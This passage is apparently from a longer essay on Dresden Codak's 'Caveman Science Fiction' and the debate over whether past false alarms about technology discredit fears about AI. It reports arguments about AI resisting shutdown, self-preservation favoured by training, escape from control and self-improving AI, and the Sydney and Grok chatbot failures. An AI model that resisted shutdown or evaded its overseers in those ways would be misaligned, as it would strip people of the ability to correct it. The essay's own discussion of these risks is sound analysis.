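TV Tropes calls Diaz an "avowed transhumanist", and some readers in 2009 assumed the same. Diaz's own recorded remarks are more guarded. In the CBR interview, Diaz recalled learning of the Singularity as a formal idea mainly from readers, and not having known that organisations were devoted to it. The idea suited Kimiko, whose obsession went beyond avoiding death. "It's really about trying to not be human," Diaz said, adding that the promise of escaping her frailties and insecurities was very tempting for Kimiko.

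Kimiko does not speak for Diaz either. Diaz said the two were much less alike than most people would think, and called Kimiko a parody of a misanthropic nerd and of a mostly teenage obsession with robots and Isaac Asimov's stories. TV Tropes' *Trivia / Dresden Codak* reports, without giving a source, that Diaz has likened Kimiko's version of transhumanism to Diaz's own views as a teenager. That fits Diaz's note on an early strip about Tomorrow Man, who dies on a trip to the future. Diaz called his journey a metaphor for "the youthful obsession with progress".

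The later serial "Dark Science", which began in 2010, is more favorable to enhancement. Kimiko has her brain moved into a wholly mechanical body, can see the stars by day and feels properly alive for the first time. The trouble comes from the city's officials, who are so incompetent that one department examines Kimiko and concludes that she is a weather balloon. They control the use of technology that could meet every need.

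None of this is an opinion about real AI. The second part of the CBR interview covered fans, role-playing games and favourite comics, and didn't return to the Singularity. Diaz doesn't appear to have made any well-known statement since about whether advanced AI is dangerous. The closest on record is the fear behind "Hob", which was a fear of people who let machines do their living for them.

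## Does the parody apply to fears about AI?

No well-known response to fears about AI seems to use "Caveman Science Fiction" or its catchphrase. Diaz published the strip thirteen years before ChatGPT came out. The notices in Weird Things and Gizmodo don't mention AI, and neither does anyone in the MetaFilter thread. But the argument that readers draw from the strip is very common in debates about AI, and its best-known version mentions fire.

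### Fire again

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words in which he told people to stop "freaking out" about AI, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*. Andreessen (2023) argues that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic, and that AI is now setting one off too. He traces the fear back to Prometheus. Fire can burn down whole cities, he says, but it also kept people warm and made civilisation possible. He concludes, "Just because premodern man freaked out like this doesn't mean we have to." His argument is close to that of Diaz's strip, though he makes it seriously and doesn't mention the strip.

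He concedes that many technologies have had bad results, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. So his history of panics can explain why people would fear AI even if it were harmless, but it can't show that AI is harmless. For that, he argues that AI is code which people own and control, that it isn't alive and has no goals, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

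In notes in the margins of Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where they appear in the Pessimists Archive, the collection of old scares that Andreessen relies on. Jacobs also notices that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor but later insists that AI is only mathematics and doesn't want anything. Andreessen could answer that a program can give patient, kindly replies without feeling anything, but then a program could also do harm without malice, and the toaster comparison doesn't rule that out.

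### Coffee and halibut

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to the argument in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), after reading a thread about people who had once been afraid of coffee. He begins by reducing the argument to the claim that because somebody was wrong to worry about coffee, people are wrong to worry about AI. He thinks this is no better than saying that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish, AI is a fish.

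He then considers better arguments that the speaker might have meant. One is that most technologies turn out fine. He rejects this because people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Another is that prophecies of doom always fail. He answers that the overpopulation scare wasn't about everyone dying, and that plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true, such as those of the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

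Both rejections are too quick. Other people's use of overpopulation as an example doesn't weaken the principle for someone like Andreessen, who applies it only to technologies. And a reader replying at Astral Codex Ten objected that nobody had predicted those three disasters far in advance, which makes them poor examples of successful prediction.

Alexander also tests an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI risk, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had admired this as a lesson in humility, but he now sees that it has the same form as the coffee argument. In both, someone reasons that because one denial was mistaken, another may be too. At most, such an example refutes somebody who is absolutely certain, and few people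 are. For example, hearing that someone once won the lottery is no reason to be less confident of losing it.

The speaker may mention coffee to remind listeners of many other needless scares, such as the one about violent video games. In that case, Alexander says, the speaker must show that needless scares are more common than failures to worry enough, such as those over tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin. He doubts that anyone has shown this or could.

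His last suggestion is that coffee might be one small piece of evidence in a larger case, much as good tanks are some evidence that Russia will win a war. How much such evidence counts depends on how the speaker found it. A randomly chosen fact that favours Russia should move a listener slightly, but one from somebody who was looking for such facts should hardly move a listener at all. The comic's examples, fire and latrines, were chosen because they would make a good joke, so they should count for little as evidence.

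Some people who warn about AI also do badly on this test. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists thirteen ways in which superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could go wrong, and matches each with cases where a similar pattern has done serious harm. The list is evidence against the claim that such failures are pure fantasy. But the essay's purpose was to find cases where things had gone wrong, so it can't show how often these patterns lead to harm.

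The best reply to Alexander came from a reader who thought people were applying a different rule, that threats usually come to nothing when the person describing them gains from being believed. That rule is sensible when a stranger is selling lightning rods, but whether it is a good way to treat people who warn about AI depends on who they are and what they gain.

### Is AI like electricity?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case for treating AI like earlier inventions. They argue from how technologies spread, rather than from a count of past false alarms. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, and then people and organisations learn to use those products. Each step has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory doesn't bring an equally sudden change outside it.

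Electricity is their main example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines, which meant changing how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep people cautious wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, and they think people can stay in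 control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to bring harms like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and they want governments to regulate dangerous uses. They present their forecast as the median outcome, the middle of the range of possibilities. Somebody could accept it and still think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

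*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Alexander belongs. It says that they looked at the most cautious users, when the most eager ones set the pace of adoption. While hospitals were still holding meetings about sepsis tools, doctors began asking ChatGPT for advice on their own, and the group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions.

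AI companies are the most eager users of AI. They can put a new model to work on AI research at once, without redesigning a factory or asking a hospital board. AI Futures Project expects this to produce AI that improves itself until it is far beyond human ability. If that happened inside one company, the slow spread of AI through the rest of the economy would not protect anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger comes mainly from putting AI to use, and they expect the automation of research to be gradual. AI Futures Project agrees that it will be gradual, but compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

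Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes the simpler point that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike all earlier ones. This seems right. Speed affects how much time people have to respond, but it doesn't determine whether a machine that can make plans belongs in the same reference class as electricity.

### Borrowed plots

Some predictions about AI do sound like the punished-inventor plot of films, with a computer in place of the monster. A brilliant team builds a machine, ignores the warnings, and dies when the machine turns on them. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, Timothy B. Lee examines the devices writers use to hold such stories together and asks whether they fit real machine learning. A harsher passage in *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) treats those who expect AI to bring a golden age and those who expect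 it to kill everyone as rival sects, both raised on postwar science fiction, mostly through films, television and comic books.

The fear is older than films, though. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* describes an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper in which Samuel Butler, a farmer who later became a well-known novelist, warned about the evolution of machines and called for their destruction. Butler had never seen a computer, so his letter isn't evidence about AI.

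A prediction can resemble fiction and still be true. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914, and the physicist Leo Szilard had read it before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who rejects stories as evidence that a technology is dangerous should also reject them as evidence that it is safe.

The resemblance does affect which risks people take seriously. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) says that talk of AI killing everyone sounds so much like dystopian science fiction that many reasonable researchers also dismiss risks that don't. One such risk is email fraud. A swindler may need hours of research on a victim to impersonate their boss convincingly, so only rich victims are worth the trouble. A language model could do this research cheaply on everybody.

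Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that people make a similar mistake when they conclude that AI couldn't destroy humanity because they can't believe in an AI that escapes control. Ridiculing the escape scenario doesn't address what he considers the main danger, which is the power AI would give people by making terrible weapons easier to build.

Carlini also describes a false alarm from within AI. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner to discuss the dangers of its new language model, GPT-2, and he went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reason. The model was too weak to hurt anyone, and the people who worried about what later models could do had a point.

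This makes the argument from past false alarms hard to apply to AI. Long experience with fire is a good guide to its risks because fire hasn't changed since the Stone Age, but GPT-2's harmlessness is weak evidence that a system with the same name and much greater capabilities would also be harmless.

### Tools and agents

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a reason to treat advanced AI differently from fire, which can't plan around the people trying to put it out. Companies train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they can't choose exactly what a system will end up pursuing. A chess program defends its queen and blocks its opponent's plans without being alive or having feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable system with aims in the real world to get round obstacles in the same way, including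 people trying to switch it off.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten have argued about how far the parody applies to fears about AI. One thought a rogue superintelligence unlikely but said even an old Atari would be dangerous if it controlled nuclear weapons, so the problem is what people connect to a computer. Another replied that self-preservation is no use to a program that only plays the board game Go, but helps with almost any goal in the real world, so training would tend to favour it. The second reader's claim is the one that matters for AI risk, and whether it holds depends on how consistently future systems pursue goals.

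Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people may get only one chance. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but if a system is powerful enough to overcome everyone who might correct it, nobody can fix it after its first serious failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs. In Diaz's strip, by contrast, a caveman always survives to say "Me go too far!", and real people had many thousands of years to learn about fire from their mistakes.

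The argument from past false alarms has another weakness. Nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so every past prediction of extinction that anyone can examine is false, whether the danger was large or small. This doesn't make any new prediction more likely to be true, and people can still learn something from smaller disasters and near misses.

Narayanan and Kapoor again give the best reply. They say that a system has to work reliably in less important jobs long before anyone trusts it with important decisions, and that one that disastrously misunderstands its instructions would fail in those jobs. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that good behaviour in a weak or closely watched system is a poor guide to what a stronger one will do when it has a real chance of achieving its goals.

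Andreessen objects that claims like this are unscientific because nobody has said what would prove them wrong. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the assumptions behind warnings of existential risk and argue for focusing less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how people build AI into society. Researchers can't test the prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to report the result, but they can test some of the steps that lead to it, such as whether a system given a task will harm people who are in the way.

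The comparison with fire does apply to AI in one respect, the benefits people would lose by giving it up. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Readers at Astral Codex Ten objected that this would require far more than nuclear treaties did, since the great powers already had the weapons when they signed. Andreessen thinks AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever made. If he is right, giving it up for good would be a loss like the one the cavemen would have suffered without fire. People could still survive that loss, and could reverse it if they changed their minds.

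### Two chatbots that went wrong

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that developers sometimes miss failures that look obvious afterwards. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. AI Futures Project describes a worse case from 2025. After an untested update, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, declared itself "MechaHitler" and produced abusive posts for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

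Both chatbots behaved in ways that their makers didn't want without being alive, so Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster isn't very reassuring. But neither came close to causing a catastrophe. They produced disturbing text, and nothing suggests that either could have stopped its makers from switching it off.

The Grok case is still a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a very public failure barely interrupted the system's use. They could reply that mistakes on a social network do little harm compared with mistakes in a hospital, and that people will be stricter where more is at stake.

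### Who is a technophobe?

The cavemen in the strip are technophobes, but that description doesn't fit Yudkowsky well. According to Arc, he declared in 1998, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", and founded his institute in 2000 in the hope of bringing on the Singularity. His younger self sounds a good deal like Kimiko Ross. He later decided that AI might destroy humanity, but his argument, whatever its flaws, doesn't rest on a dislike of machines.

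Many others who warn about AI build it for a living. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Carlini wrote his essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, and said he was very excited by what language models could do.

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the same 2023 statement, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He saw a risk worth taking seriously but "not something to panic over". So a long list of signatures is weaker evidence of agreement or panic than it looks.

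None of this proves the warnings true, and some critics think it makes them more suspect. Andreessen draws on the history of Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers got rich from the ban. He says some AI executives are bootleggers, who want regulations that would keep out smaller competitors, and that people paid to study AI risk have a motive to find it. An essay in the magazine Noema, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, argues that treating AI as too arcane for ordinary people to understand, and its progress as beyond question, helps concentrate authority in the companies that own it.

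The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable for a company that asks for rules its rivals can't afford to follow. It fits Geoffrey Hinton less well. He pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The suspicion also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups and would profit if governments left them alone. In the dispute over leaded petrol, the people with the most money at stake said there was nothing to fear.
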